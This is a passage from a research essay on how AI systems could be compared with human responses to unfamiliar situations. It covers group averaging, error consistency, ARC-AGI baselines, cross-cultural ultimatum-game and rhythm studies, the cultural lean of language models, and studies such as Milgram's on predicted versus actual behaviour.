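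Zhou and colleagues wanted to model generalization, so their published analysis of the invented figures leaves out the 42 people who copied. This is reasonable for their purpose, but it removes almost a third of the participants from the human pattern that a model has to match, and copying is also a human response to an unfamiliar request.

### Averaging a divided group

Suppose half of a group extrapolates some examples to 20 and the other half to 10. A model that answers 15 matches the group's mean but no individual's answer. The Zebon task is a realistic example. If everyone followed their own rule perfectly, the 16 people with the V would answer 98 for 140 units and the 12 with the zigzag would answer 10. Their average would be about 60, which is far from either answer.

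Averages work well when everyone follows the same rule and makes random slips, because the slips tend to cancel out. But they mislead when people follow different rules, and the average alone doesn't show which is the case. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* cites the psychologist William Estes's warning that a mean curve can arise from an infinite variety of individual curves. If each person discovers a rule suddenly, but at a different moment, the group's average performance rises smoothly, and a model that learns smoothly will fit the average even though no individual learns that way.

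A model could instead answer 20 half the time and 10 half the time. It would match the group on this question, but it might contradict itself on the next. Suppose that five questions all depend on the same choice between two rules, and the model picks one at random for each question. It will give five consistent answers in only one run out of 16, whereas a person who had settled on a rule would usually keep to it. The formula for humanlike generalization compares the model with people one situation at a time, so the model could pass in every situation and still produce a set of answers that people would rarely give.

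The remedy is to compare each person's whole set of answers, which requires knowing who gave each answer. A model could then sample one way of generalizing at the start and use it throughout. Training a model on the distribution of human answers to each question separately doesn't produce this consistency. Even a consistent model would resemble only one kind of person, selected at random.

The sizes of the groups may not be stable either. *Humans display interindividual differences in the latent mechanisms underlying fear generalization behaviour* sorted people by whether their fear of new stimuli followed the actual or the perceived difference in size. The share who followed actual size was 27.5 percent in both experiments, but the share who followed perceived size was 12.5 percent in the first and 45 percent in the second. A model that matched the proportions in the first experiment would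 not have matched those in the second.

### Counting shared mistakes

Researchers usually calculate error consistency with a statistic called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two people agree on a picture if both identify it correctly or both get it wrong. Suppose each identifies 80 out of 100 pictures correctly. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should both be right on about 64 pictures and both wrong on about 4, so chance agreement is 0.68. If they agree on 80 pictures, kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.375. They are then both wrong on 10 pictures, compared with the 4 expected by chance. Kappa would be 1 if they were wrong on the same 20 pictures and −0.25 if they were never wrong on the same picture.

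In *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026) compare image models with people on six tests and quote the human ceiling for several of them from earlier work. The ceiling is a kappa of about 0.39 for photographs distorted in various ways, and 83 percent for a test where people choose which of two altered image patches looks more like the original.

Another of their tests uses CIFAR-10H, a set of small photographs that many people have sorted into ten categories, so each picture has a distribution of human answers. The test measures cross-entropy, which is lower when one group's distribution gives high probability to the answers another group gives. Between separate groups of people, it is 0.55 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms), which is equivalent to one group giving a typical probability of about 58 percent to each answer from the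 other. If people disagree about a picture, even a perfect match between groups has a cross-entropy above zero. For a picture that people split evenly between "cat" and "dog", the best possible score is 0.69 nats.

People agree far more on some unnatural images. Chang Ortega and colleagues also use pictures that combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another, and people classify about 96 percent of these by shape. Few participants can have seen such objects before, yet their answers give a model a clear target.

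The word "ceiling" is a little misleading, because a model can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose that for each picture, 70 percent of people give one answer and 30 percent give another. Two people chosen at random agree 58 percent of the time, but a model that always gives the majority answer agrees with a random person 70 percent of the time. The model exceeds the ceiling even though hardly anyone sides with the majority every time. A low ceiling also makes a test easier to pass. If people agreed only as often as chance, a model that guessed at random would reach the ceiling.

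### Pictures that people can no longer recognize

Studying how agreement changes as inputs become less familiar requires a way to measure how unfamiliar an input is to people. Researchers can compare a new input with a machine's training data, but they have no record of everything a person has seen. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, propose measuring unfamiliarity by how much worse people do on an input than on ordinary ones.

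They applied this idea to an existing collection of human answers to photographs, in which people chose among 16 categories. The photographs had been through distortions such as blurring, loss of contrast and added noise. Each strength of each distortion counts as one condition, which gives 65 conditions with four participants in each. The novelty of a condition is then a quantity called Glass's delta:

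delta = (mean score on distorted pictures − mean score on undistorted pictures) / standard deviation of scores on undistorted pictures.

The score is the logit of accuracy, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of correct answers. If people got 95 percent right on undistorted pictures and 50 percent right on distorted ones, the mean scores would be about 2.94 and 0. With a standard deviation of 0.5, delta would be about −5.9. A more negative delta means the condition is further from ordinary seeing. Delta puts blurring and loss of contrast on the same scale, although their physical settings can't be compared directly.

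Statistical clustering of the deltas gave four regimes, which Xu and colleagues call reference, near, far and extreme. People did better than chance in 54 of the 65 conditions, and the other 11 made up the extreme regime.

They then measured how much people agreed, using error consistency and misclassification agreement, which is how often two people who are both wrong choose the same wrong answer. In the near regime, people tended to fail on the same pictures whatever the distortion, and often gave the same wrong answer. Xu and colleagues suggest that many viewers can mistake a mildly distorted picture for the same other thing. In the far regime, agreement was lower and depended more on the distortion. When contrast was very low, for instance, people still failed on the same pictures but rarely gave the same wrong answer. In the extreme regime, agreement broke down on both measures.

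Misclassification agreement broke down because people gave different wrong answers to the same input. Low accuracy alone need not have this effect. If everyone who could no longer recognize a dog had called it a bear, agreement would have stayed high.

The study also compared people with older convolutional networks, vision transformers, and vision-language models, which learn from pictures together with text. In general, people's errors were more like other people's than like any model's. Of the models, vision-language models were the most consistently humanlike. Convolutional networks were closer to people than vision transformers were on slightly unusual inputs (the near regime), but vision transformers were closer on very unusual ones (the far regime). A model's similarity to people in the near regime was therefore a poor guide to its similarity in the far regime.

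Xu and colleagues leave the extreme regime out of these rankings because people show no meaningful agreement there for a model to match. This is sensible for a study of vision, but the same exclusion for an AI that has to act in situations nobody has faced would leave out some of the situations that matter most.

The method equates novelty with difficulty, which limits how much one can infer about such situations. A friend's face in thick fog is hard to recognize but not new. A picture with the shape of a cat and the texture of an elephant is new to almost everyone, but if people find it easy to name, delta will place it close to ordinary photographs. The breakdown in the extreme regime shows what happens when people can't recognize what they are looking at. People who consider an unprecedented moral question may understand all the facts, so they might agree more than viewers of an unrecognizable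 picture, or disagree for quite different reasons.

Calculating delta also requires correct labels. The photograph showed a dog before anyone blurred it, so it has a correct label. There is no agreed answer to whether it is wrong to delete a computer copy of someone's mind, so researchers can't calculate accuracy, delta or error consistency for that question. They could still count how often people give the same answer. But if they also used disagreement to measure novelty, it would be true by definition that people disagree about novel cases.

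### Which human is the baseline

Benchmarks often compare an AI with a single figure for "human performance". People's results vary, so someone has to decide how to get one baseline from them. The ARC-AGI puzzle benchmarks, which test how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, have done this in three different ways.

The first, ARC-AGI-1, listed a human panel score of 98 percent. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, an online post, reports that this was the score of one person who had attempted all 100 private tasks. For ARC-AGI-2, the listed human score is 100 percent, but the post argues, based on the benchmark's technical paper, that about 53 percent would be more accurate. The gap is possible because the benchmark kept only tasks that at least two people had solved. If ten people try the same ten tasks and exactly two people solve each task, the group has solved all of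 them, but the average person has solved 20 percent.

ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, and it scores players by how few actions they need. Ten members of the public try each game. The Decoder reported that at launch in March 2026, the baseline was the second-best of these ten first-time players. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this left too much to luck, because in at least one level an unlucky early choice could make the lowest action count impossible to reach, however well someone played afterwards. Under the current rule, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the organizers rank the people who completed each level by number of actions and use the upper median as the baseline, which is the third-best out of four or five.

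*VISTA* (2026) gives the scoring formula. If the baseline player needs *h* actions and the AI needs *a*, the AI's score on the level is (*h* / *a*)², capped at 1.15. An unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more in the average, and the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels the AI completed. ARC Prize counts only actions that affect the game, so an AI can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty.

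The choice of baseline can make a large difference. Suppose five of the ten people complete a level, taking 8, 10, 14, 20 and 40 actions, and an AI takes 14.

| Baseline | Actions | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| Best person | 8 | 33% |
| Second-best person | 10 | 51% |
| Upper median of those who finished | 14 | 100% |
| Mean of those who finished | 18.4 | 115% |

So the same play could count as far below human level or above it. In the actual benchmark, switching from second-best to upper median raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

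Forum user momom2 objects that the benchmark includes games that only two in ten people can solve, and then takes the median among those who succeeded. The example supports part of this complaint. Scored against the upper median, the ten people average 39 percent on the level, because five of them score zero. So "100 percent" means playing as efficiently as a typical successful player, and an ordinary person may score well below that. This is a reasonable standard for a test of skill, as long as readers don't mistake it for average human performance. Other benchmarks use different standards. AI GameStore, for example, sets 100 at the median human player's score.

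AI systems have now reached the human baseline on ARC-AGI-3, at least under favourable conditions. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7 percent for that model with the standard setup. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has scored 100 percent with a setup adapted to it. Neither score shows whether the models explore a new game as people do, since two players can take entirely different routes in the same number of actions.

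All these baselines also depend on ranking people. A player who uses fewer actions ranks higher, so there is a best player, a second-best and a median. If people differ over whether to delete the copy of someone's mind, their answers have no such order, and a benchmark's organizers would have to decide which answers count as better before they could identify the median person.

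## How responses to new situations differ between cultures

The experiments on unfamiliar inputs drew on a narrow range of people. Herzog and Goldwater recruited their participants online, for example, and Little and colleagues tested psychology students. People in the WEIRD societies that supply most psychology samples may agree with one another more than people in general do. To test this, researchers have to present the same new situation to people who grew up in very different places.

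### A new game in fifteen societies

In the ultimatum game, two players who don't know each other's identity bargain once over a sum of money. The proposer offers the responder a share, and they divide the money that way if the responder accepts, but neither gets anything if the responder refuses. A responder who cared only about money would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer as little as possible. University students instead most often offer half, offer 40 to 45 percent on average, and reject offers of 20 percent about half the time.

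Students in different countries play the ultimatum game in much the same way, so researchers were surprised in 1996 when the Machiguenga, who farm forest clearings in the Peruvian Amazon, made far lower offers. Twelve field researchers then took the game to fifteen small-scale societies of foragers, herders and farmers. *‘Economic Man’ in Cross-cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2005) reported the results from 564 pairs of players, who played for at least a day's local wages. Average offers ranged from about 26 percent of the stake in one society to 58 percent in another.

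| Society | Average offer | Most common offer | Offers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machiguenga (Peru) | 26% | 15% | 1 of 21 |
| Hadza (Tanzania) | 33% | 20% | 13 of 55 |
| Tsimane (Bolivia) | 37% | 50% | 0 of 70 |
| Gnau (Papua New Guinea) | 38% | 40% | 10 of 25 |
| Au (Papua New Guinea) | 43% | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| Orma (Kenya) | 44% | 50% | 2 of 56 |
| Aché (Paraguay) | 48% | 40% | 0 of 51 |

Responders differed as much as proposers did. The Hadza rejected 9 of the 21 offers that gave them 20 percent or less, while the Machiguenga rejected 1 of 10. The Au and Gnau rejected offers above half about as often as offers below half, whereas anyone who had studied only students would have expected people to accept larger offers more readily.

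Some of the variation could have arisen because different researchers ran the game in different places, but Joseph Henrich ran it himself, with the same protocol, in three of them. The average offer was 26 percent among the Machiguenga in the Amazon, 34 percent among the Mapuche, farmers in Chile, and 48 percent among graduate students at UCLA. He knew the students personally, as field researchers often know the villagers they test. The average offer at UCLA was 85 percent higher than among the Machiguenga, whereas multiplying the stakes by as much as 25 changes students' offers by only 1 or 2 percent.

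Another researcher, John Patton, tested the Achuar and the Quichua, who live in one community in Ecuador and often intermarry. He paired players at random across the two groups, so all proposers faced the same chance of rejection. On average, Achuar proposers still offered 43 percent and Quichua proposers 25 percent.

### What players took the game to be

The game was new to most of these players, but many treated it as partly familiar. Henrich and colleagues suggest that people in some societies began by "seeking analogues in their daily life" and then did whatever was appropriate in those situations.

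The best evidence comes from a second game, the public goods game, which 24 of the Orma played in groups of four. Each player received some money and could put any part of it into a common fund. The experimenter doubled the fund and divided it equally among the four, so each coin a player put in returned only half a coin to that player. The Orma immediately recognized the *harambee*, a collection their households make for a road or a school, and named the experiment "the harambee game". They contributed 58 percent of their money on average. The Orma expect richer households to give more to a harambee, and richer players did give more in the game. In the ultimatum game, which the Orma did not connect with the harambee, wealth made no difference to offers. If richer Orma were simply more generous, they should have given more in both games.

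Local customs may also explain the odd rejections in Papua New Guinea. Among the Au and Gnau, someone who accepts a gift, even an unrequested one, must repay it when and how the giver chooses. People therefore often refuse very large gifts, and a responder who saw 60 percent of the money as such a gift had reason to refuse it too. In Lamalera, Indonesia, whale hunters divide each catch into shares fixed in advance for the crew, the sail maker and others. Most proposers there offered half, and most of the rest offered more. The Aché, whose hunters leave their prey outside the camp for others to find, made high offers, while the Hadza, whose hunters sometimes wait until dark to sneak meat home, made low ones.

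Researchers proposed most of these explanations after seeing the results, and a good ethnographer could probably find a local custom to fit almost any pattern of play. The researcher also suggested the analogy to the Aché by comparing the game to the way they divide the fat of hunted animals. The harambee explanation is stronger because it accounts for which players gave more and in which of the two games.

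If Henrich and colleagues are right, people in very different societies may generalize by the same method, which is to find a familiar case that resembles the new one and apply its rules. Their answers differ because different cases are familiar to them. An AI could copy the method, but it would also need a set of customs to apply, and somebody would have to decide which societies' customs to use.

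The wording of the task can change which familiar case comes to mind. In experiments with students, players contributed less to a common fund when the researchers presented it as a joint investment than when they presented it as a contribution to a social event, although the payoffs were the same. A cue can also affect one population strongly and another hardly at all. Reducing anonymity made Chinese students, especially those from the mainland, much more cooperative and had no effect on Canadians. In the formula for humanlike generalization, one therefore cannot use the same elicitation conditions *c* for every reference population G.

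### How much the group explains

Some samples were small, with only 10 pairs each of Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols, although the average of 38 pairs per society was higher than in a well-known comparison of students in four countries. Procedures also varied: players in Lamalera divided cigarettes instead of cash so the game wouldn't look like gambling, and some researchers gave responders invented low offers to see whether they would reject them. Henrich and colleagues found no reliable link between these variations and the results. The comparisons that used a single experimenter and protocol avoid most of this problem.

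Group membership explained only about 12 percent of the variance in individual offers, which is a more important limit for anyone choosing a reference population. At that share, if offers within each society had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, the typical gap (root mean square) between two players' offers would be about 21 points within a society and about 23 points across societies. Knowing where a player lives therefore only slightly improves a guess about that player's offer, even though the average offers in some societies differ widely. Age, sex, education and wealth did not consistently explain the remaining variance.

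The average offers were more predictable. Two features of a society together accounted for 47 percent of the variance in average offers between societies. One was how much people depend on cooperation outside the family for their living, and the other combined market involvement, settlement size and political complexity. Offers rose with both. These measures are rough, since the field researchers produced most of the rankings by standing in a line and swapping places until they all agreed on the order.

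The right groups to compare were also unclear. Among the Tsimane, a player's village predicted offers better than anything else. Hadza in the largest camp offered 40 percent on average and those in smaller camps 27 percent, although people move freely between camps. But Kazakhs and Torguud Mongols played similarly despite deep cultural and historical differences. A single description of how the Hadza respond may therefore be too broad, while Kazakhs and Torguud may not need separate ones.

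Proposers did not commonly offer the smallest possible amount in any society. In three societies, the researchers also ran a version in which the responder cannot refuse. Few or none of the proposers kept everything, although keeping everything is the most common choice among students. An AI that always offered the minimum would therefore be unlike people in any of the societies tested, but this rules out only one extreme. Responders in about half of the societies accepted nearly every offer, much as pure self-interest predicts.

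### Rhythms from random clicks

Cultures might differ less in how they hear a few clicks than in how they bargain, since bargaining depends heavily on local rules about property and gifts. *Commonality and variation in mental representations of music* (Jacoby, Polak and colleagues, 2024) tested this in 39 groups of people in 15 countries. Each listener heard a repeating two-second pattern of three clicks, with random gaps between them, and tapped along. A computer averaged the taps and played the result back as the next pattern. This continued for five rounds, so the changes each listener introduced could build up.

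The procedure works because small biases add up. Suppose a listener favours a first gap of 500 milliseconds, and each reproduction moves halfway towards it. A gap of 580 milliseconds becomes 540, then 520, 510, 505 and 502.5. By the fifth round, the rhythm mostly reflects the listener's bias rather than the random starting point. More generally, if listeners combine what they hear with fixed prior expectations according to Bayes' theorem, each rhythm will eventually turn up as often as its prior probability implies. Researchers can therefore map those expectations by starting from many random patterns. These prior probabilities are the same kind of quantity as the prior odds between plus and quus.

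All 39 groups favoured rhythms whose gaps form ratios of small whole numbers. Every group favoured the even rhythm 1:1:1 and the rhythm 1:1:2, in which the last gap is twice as long as each of the others. On average, 70 percent of the final reproductions fell within a third of the space of possible rhythms. The design did not force this result, because listeners without such preferences would have produced rhythms spread evenly over the whole space.

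Beyond the simplest rhythms, preferences often followed local music. The rhythm 3:3:2 was strongest among dancers from a village in Mali, and it featured in 46 percent of the excerpts researchers recorded from their repertoire. Traditional musicians in Turkey, Bulgaria and Botswana favoured 2:2:3. Drummers in Mali also favoured 7:2:3, which they recognized as the rhythm of a popular dance called Maraka. Suppose a random pattern has gaps of 740, 740 and 520 milliseconds, very close to 3:3:2. The Malian dancers would probably settle on 3:3:2. Tsimane listeners, who showed no preference for that rhythm, would tend to drift elsewhere, perhaps to 1:1:1. Both groups would be responding to the same unfamiliar sound in a typically human way.

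Testing only students and online participants would understate this variety, because their preferences were more similar across countries, and closer to those of Americans, than other groups' preferences were. In Mali, students spoke nearly the same languages as the local drummers and dancers but had clearly different preferences. A developer who checked an AI against an online panel from fifteen countries could therefore find a fairly consistent "human" response that many people in those same countries don't share.

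Jacoby and colleagues chose many of their groups for their distinctive musical traditions. This makes the shared preferences more impressive, but it also means we can't use the study to estimate how common the differences are worldwide. The study also doesn't show where the shared preferences come from. They may be innate, or people may learn them from music that uses simple ratios for some other reason, such as the regular way bodies move. If people learn them, future music could change them, and an AI that matched today's listeners would then gradually stop being humanlike.

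### The dispute over a visual illusion

The Müller-Lyer illusion was for years the most striking evidence that culture affects even basic responses. In the illusion, two lines are equally long, but the one with arrowheads turned inwards looks longer than the one with ordinary arrowheads. In the 1960s, Marshall Segall and colleagues tested nearly 2,000 people in 16 samples. They reported a strong illusion among Americans in Evanston, Illinois, and almost none among San hunter-gatherers in southern Africa. They proposed that people who grow up among carpentered walls learn to see such arrowheads as the corners of rooms and buildings. The illusion later became a leading example in the 2010 paper in which Henrich and two co-authors warned psychologists about relying on WEIRD samples.

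Amir and Firestone (2025), in *Is visual perception WEIRD?*, argue that culture almost certainly doesn't create the illusion. Animals from very different habitats are subject to it. It works with curves or dots in place of straight lines, and people feel it when they run a finger over raised lines, even if they have been blind from birth. In one study, surgeons in India removed cataracts from nine children aged 8 to 16 who had been blind since infancy and had never clearly seen a carpentered room. Within hours of first seeing clearly, all nine showed the illusion on every version of the figure.

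The older cross-cultural data also have serious problems. In 1905, the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers found the illusion to be strongest among two forest peoples in India, ahead of the English. In Segall's survey, the Bété of Ivory Coast lived in rectangular houses with rectangular doors and windows, yet showed one of the weakest illusions. Segall's team also excluded people who chose the illusory line on every trial, reasoning that such answers might reflect confusion or bias, but someone who experienced a very strong illusion would answer the same way. When these people are included, the Zulu sample moves closer to the Western ones.

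Amir and Firestone make a strong case that the Müller-Lyer illusion doesn't originate in culture. It is less clear whether the illusion is stronger in some cultures than in others, since poor evidence for a difference doesn't show that there is none. Newer comparisons of city dwellers in Britain and the United States with rural Namibians report large differences on other illusions, so it remains open whether culture affects vision more generally. Still, nearly everyone may share the Müller-Lyer illusion, which would make it a common target for an AI meant to see as people do. The dispute doesn't affect the findings on bargaining and rhythm, which rest on separate data.

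### Which humans language models resemble

A language model also has some population that its answers resemble most, whether or not its developers chose one. *Which Humans?*, a 2023 paper by Atari, Xue and colleagues, compared the answers of OpenAI's GPT with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations who had taken the World Values Survey, which asks about trust, religion, politics and family. GPT answered each question 1,000 times, and the paper measured how closely its answers followed each nation's averages across the questions. The similarity tended to be lower for nations that were culturally more distant from the United States. Across the 49 nations for which a measure of this distance was available, the correlation was −0.70, so cultural distance accounted for about half of the variation in similarity.

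Most of these questions concern familiar topics, so they show whose opinions GPT's answers resembled but little about how it generalized. Another of their tasks is closer to a test of generalization. Given "shampoo", "hair" and "beard", a person chooses the two that belong together. People in WEIRD societies tend to pair hair with beard, because both belong to the same category, while people elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because shampoo is used on hair. GPT's choices were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland.

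Studies of newer models mostly find a similar lean, though they use different measures and so don't update the figure of −0.70. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) found that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, like OpenAI's, generally gave answers closer to American survey answers than to Chinese ones. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini on ten personal dilemmas set in ten countries. The models' advice was more individualist than survey answers from those countries, and the gap was widest for Nigeria. The exception was Japan, where their advice was more traditional than present-day Japanese survey answers. A model can therefore misjudge a population by stereotyping it as well as by ignoring its culture.

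*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) placed ten models on a map of countries' values. All ten landed in the half that stands for self-expression, where Western countries tend to lie. Two other models refused too many questions to be placed. But changing the tone of the prompt to a friendly or combative one moved one model by 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between countries. For 49 of 117 combinations of model and question, rewording and random sampling caused more variation than there was between models. It is therefore safer to say that these models lean Western than to match them to a particular country.

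A language model can lean toward one population's responses even when it contains information about how populations differ. *The Culture Within* (2026) compared the distances between 43 countries inside language models with the distances between the same countries in the World Values Survey. The two sets of distances were correlated, and the models' distances matched the survey at least as well as geographic distances did. When a developer doesn't specify a population, however, the model's default answers amount to a choice of one.

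### Choosing the reference population

Even including everyone, which appears neutral, requires a decision about weights. If every person counts equally, the few surviving Hadza have almost no effect on the result, but if every society counts equally, one Hadza counts as much as many thousands of Indians. When societies differ, the pooled response may also be one that no actual society would give.

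Another option is to use the people affected by the AI's action as the standard. This fits the evidence that people apply local customs to new situations, and it would stop an AI from pressing a large gift on an Au villager just because generosity is welcome in Los Angeles. But the affected people may not share a custom. When a Quichua proposer faced an Achuar responder, the two lived in the same village but belonged to groups with different ideas of a normal offer. The answer can also depend on whether the local population is defined as a nation, a village or a camp.

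A developer might also want to leave out some responses because they are wrong. Zhou, Constantinides and Quercia (2025), in *Should LLMs be WEIRD?*, compared five language models and found that those less aligned with WEIRD countries were 2 to 4 percent more likely to give answers that conflicted with human rights charters. Some of the models agreed, for example, that a husband should always know where his wife is. The five models differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show that cultural variety caused this. Still, some widely held views do violate human rights. A developer who removes those views from the standard is using human rights to decide which human responses count, and needs a reason for this that doesn't come from the responses themselves.

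The choice of population matters little where populations agree, as they do in avoiding the smallest possible offer or favouring an even rhythm. Where they differ, naming a population makes the target more definite, although people within it will still vary. Unless the target can accommodate several populations at once, somebody has to choose among them on moral or political grounds, because the data describe all of them equally well.

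Even people from the same culture may not share one obvious response to something unprecedented. The Orma had a custom, the harambee, that closely resembled the public goods game, but deleting a computer copy of a person's mind has no such close parallel. One person might compare it to burning a diary, while a neighbour with the same customs might compare it to killing a patient in a coma.

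## Whether people have a response before the situation arises

Something about a person who has never thought about deleting a computer copy of someone's mind may already determine how she would respond, although she doesn't know what it is. Her response would then be like the blood type of someone who has never had a blood test. Alternatively, nothing may determine her response until she meets the case, and the way she meets it then helps to decide. She would then be like a couple who haven't yet agreed on a name for their baby, and so have no name for anyone to discover. An AI could find her response in advance by learning more about her, but only if that response already exists.

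Psychologists have often asked people to predict behaviour in an unusual situation and then put others in it. Some of these predictions failed badly, so asking people is not a reliable way to learn how they would respond. It is harder to tell whether the people tested already had a settled response that the forecasters missed.

### Forecasts of obedience

Stanley Milgram (1963), in *Behavioral Study of Obedience*, told 40 men from around New Haven that they were in a memory study. He instructed each man to shock another volunteer for every wrong answer, moving one switch higher each time, from 15 volts to 450. The other volunteer was an accomplice who received no shocks. At 300 volts the accomplice pounded on the wall and stopped answering, and after 315 volts he made no more sound. If a man hesitated, the experimenter told him to continue, and stopped the session only if he still refused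 after four such prompts. Of the 40 men, 26 (65 percent) continued to 450 volts.

Milgram also described the set-up in detail to 14 psychology students at Yale and asked how many people out of 100 would go to the end. Their estimates ranged from 0 to 3, with an average of 1.2. A group of 40 psychiatrists predicted that one person in 800 would.

*The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) reviews later forecasts that came much closer. When Don Mixon read people the method section of Milgram's own article, women on average expected 34 percent to obey fully and men expected 44 percent. Mixon then varied the description. Nobody predicted full obedience when it made clear that the learner was in danger, but 90 percent did when it played down the danger. The forecasters and Milgram's volunteers may have been responding to different situations, because the volunteers had a calm scientist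 beside them who said the shocks would cause no permanent damage. In another study, people who watched or acted out a full session gave forecasts that averaged only about 11.5 percent, but the researcher had told them that the shocks were "potentially dangerous".

Researchers also disagree about what the volunteers believed. *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (Perry, Brannigan and colleagues, 2020) analysed an unpublished study by Milgram's assistant. In 18 of 23 variations, people who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than people who had doubts. Other researchers, writing in Scientific American, reanalysed Milgram's data and concluded that disbelief does not explain why people obeyed. Both could be right if doubt raised obedience somewhat but most people would have obeyed anyway. Still, if many volunteers were unsure whether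 the shocks were real, the 65 percent obedience rate describes what people do under that uncertainty, and an AI that knows the shocks are real is in a different situation.

People do seem to have had some tendency to obey before they entered the laboratory. In Milgram's one condition with women, the obedience rate was also 65 percent. Blass compared 20 standard versions of the experiment, published between 1963 and 1985, and found no correlation between the year and the rate of obedience. Jerry Burger's partial replication decades later, summarized in FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, found largely similar levels. But the rates Blass collected ranged from 28 percent of 50 Australians to 91 percent of 57 women in another study, a wider spread than chance would produce in samples of that size. So the Yale students had missed a real tendency, but no single rate would have been correct for people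 in general.

### Imagined and actual affronts

People also mispredict their own reactions. Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 young women to imagine a job interview in which a man asked whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether it was important for women to wear bras to work. Another 50 women came to what they believed was a real interview for a research job, and 25 of them were asked these questions.

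| Response | Imagined interview | Actual interview |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer at least one question | 68% | 0% |
| Politely question or object | 62% | 40% |
| Leave | 16% | 0% |
| Simply answer | 32% | 52% |
| Feel angry | 27% | 16% |
| Feel afraid | 2% | 40% |

Nine of the 25 women asked the man why he had asked, but most of them waited until he invited questions at the end. The sample is small, but the difference in refusals is unlikely to be due to chance. If 12 percent of such women would refuse, there would be only about a 4 percent chance that none in a group of 25 did.

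Fear helps to explain the gap. In the actual interview, the more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to object, while her anger made no measurable difference. Women who only imagined the interview tended to expect to be angry, and those who did were more likely to predict that they would confront the interviewer. Interviews are frightening in themselves, but the 25 women who were asked sexual questions were more afraid than the 25 who were asked equally surprising questions without sexual content, such as whether people found them morbid.

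Kawakami, Dunn and colleagues (2009), in *Mispredicting affective and behavioral responses to racism*, compared how people predicted they would react to a racist insult aimed at someone else with how people did react. Yong (2009), in *People overestimate their reactions to racism*, describes the procedure. Half of the 120 volunteers, none of whom were black, each sat in a room with a black actor and a white actor. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on the way out, and the white actor then said nothing, made a racist remark or used a racist slur. Afterwards the volunteer chose one of the two as a partner for a word task. The other half only heard about these events and predicted their own reactions. Between 10 and 20 percent of them said they would choose the white partner, but 63 percent of those in the room did. Watching a video of the scene did not make predictions more accurate.

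The people in the room were also no more upset after a racist remark than after silence. In York University's announcement of the study, co-author Elizabeth Dunn suggests that people may limit their distress by reinterpreting a slur as a joke or a harmless remark. People predicting their own reactions may not foresee doing this.

One can't correct such forecasts by assuming that people always exaggerate. Bosson, Pinel and Vandello (2009), in *The Emotional Impact of Ambivalent Sexism*, found that students overestimated how much hostile sexism upsets women but underestimated the effect of benevolent sexism, which treats women as delicate or in need of protection.

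People have a definite response both when they imagine the interview and when they are in it, and the table has a column for each. An AI that matched the forecasts would challenge the interviewer, while one that matched the conduct would usually answer the question. In Milgram's experiment, an AI that matched the forecasts would almost always refuse to give the strongest shock, and one that matched the conduct would give it about two times in three. Many people who want a safe AI would presumably prefer the forecasts in both cases. They would then want the AI to do what people expect of themselves and each other, even though people often act differently.

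### Choosing whom to shock

What people say they would do can also differ from what people do when neither response is obviously better. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 students one cage with five mice and another with a single mouse. After 20 seconds, the five mice would get a painful shock unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. Another 83 students read a description of this choice and said what they would do. Of these, 34 percent said they would let the five mice be shocked, compared with 16 percent who did so in the laboratory.

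No mouse received a shock, and many students suspected this. On a scale from 0 (certain the shocks would come) to 100 (certain they would not), the average answer was 55. The choice was therefore less real to some of them than intended, although most said they felt very uncomfortable.

All the students had also answered ten written dilemmas about harming some to save others. These answers predicted choices in the written version of the mouse dilemma but not in the laboratory. But Evans and Brandt (2019) compared the two relationships directly and found no statistically significant difference between them. In their reply, Bostyn and Roets (2019) accepted this and said the study was too small to settle the matter.

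A larger study, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, used real shocks and human volunteers. Each of 794 participants could let two people receive a painful shock or redirect it to a third person. Their answers to hypothetical dilemmas moderately predicted what they did. They then faced the same choice again, and about a third of them switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. Bostyn adds in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality* that knowing a person's first choice "told us nothing" about the second.

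Most people repeated their choice even though the first choice did not predict the second. This can happen if, for example, 79 percent of people choose a particular option in each round, whatever they did before. About a third will then switch (2 × 0.79 × 0.21 = 0.33), and the rest will repeat their choice. A forecaster could predict the group's choices quite well in both rounds without being able to tell which individuals would make which choice.

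The participants also gave reasons based on details that a short written dilemma would probably leave out. One person felt sorry for the volunteer who was sitting alone, since the other two had each other. This participant may have already been disposed to care about people being left alone, or may have formed the concern only after seeing where the volunteers sat.

### Preferences that depend on the question

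Sometimes people's answers conflict even when the situation stays the same and only the form of the question changes. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic demonstrated this in 1971 with pairs of bets such as these:

- Safe bet: a 99 percent chance to win $4 and a 1 percent chance to lose $1.
- Long shot: a 33 percent chance to win $16 and a 67 percent chance to lose $2.

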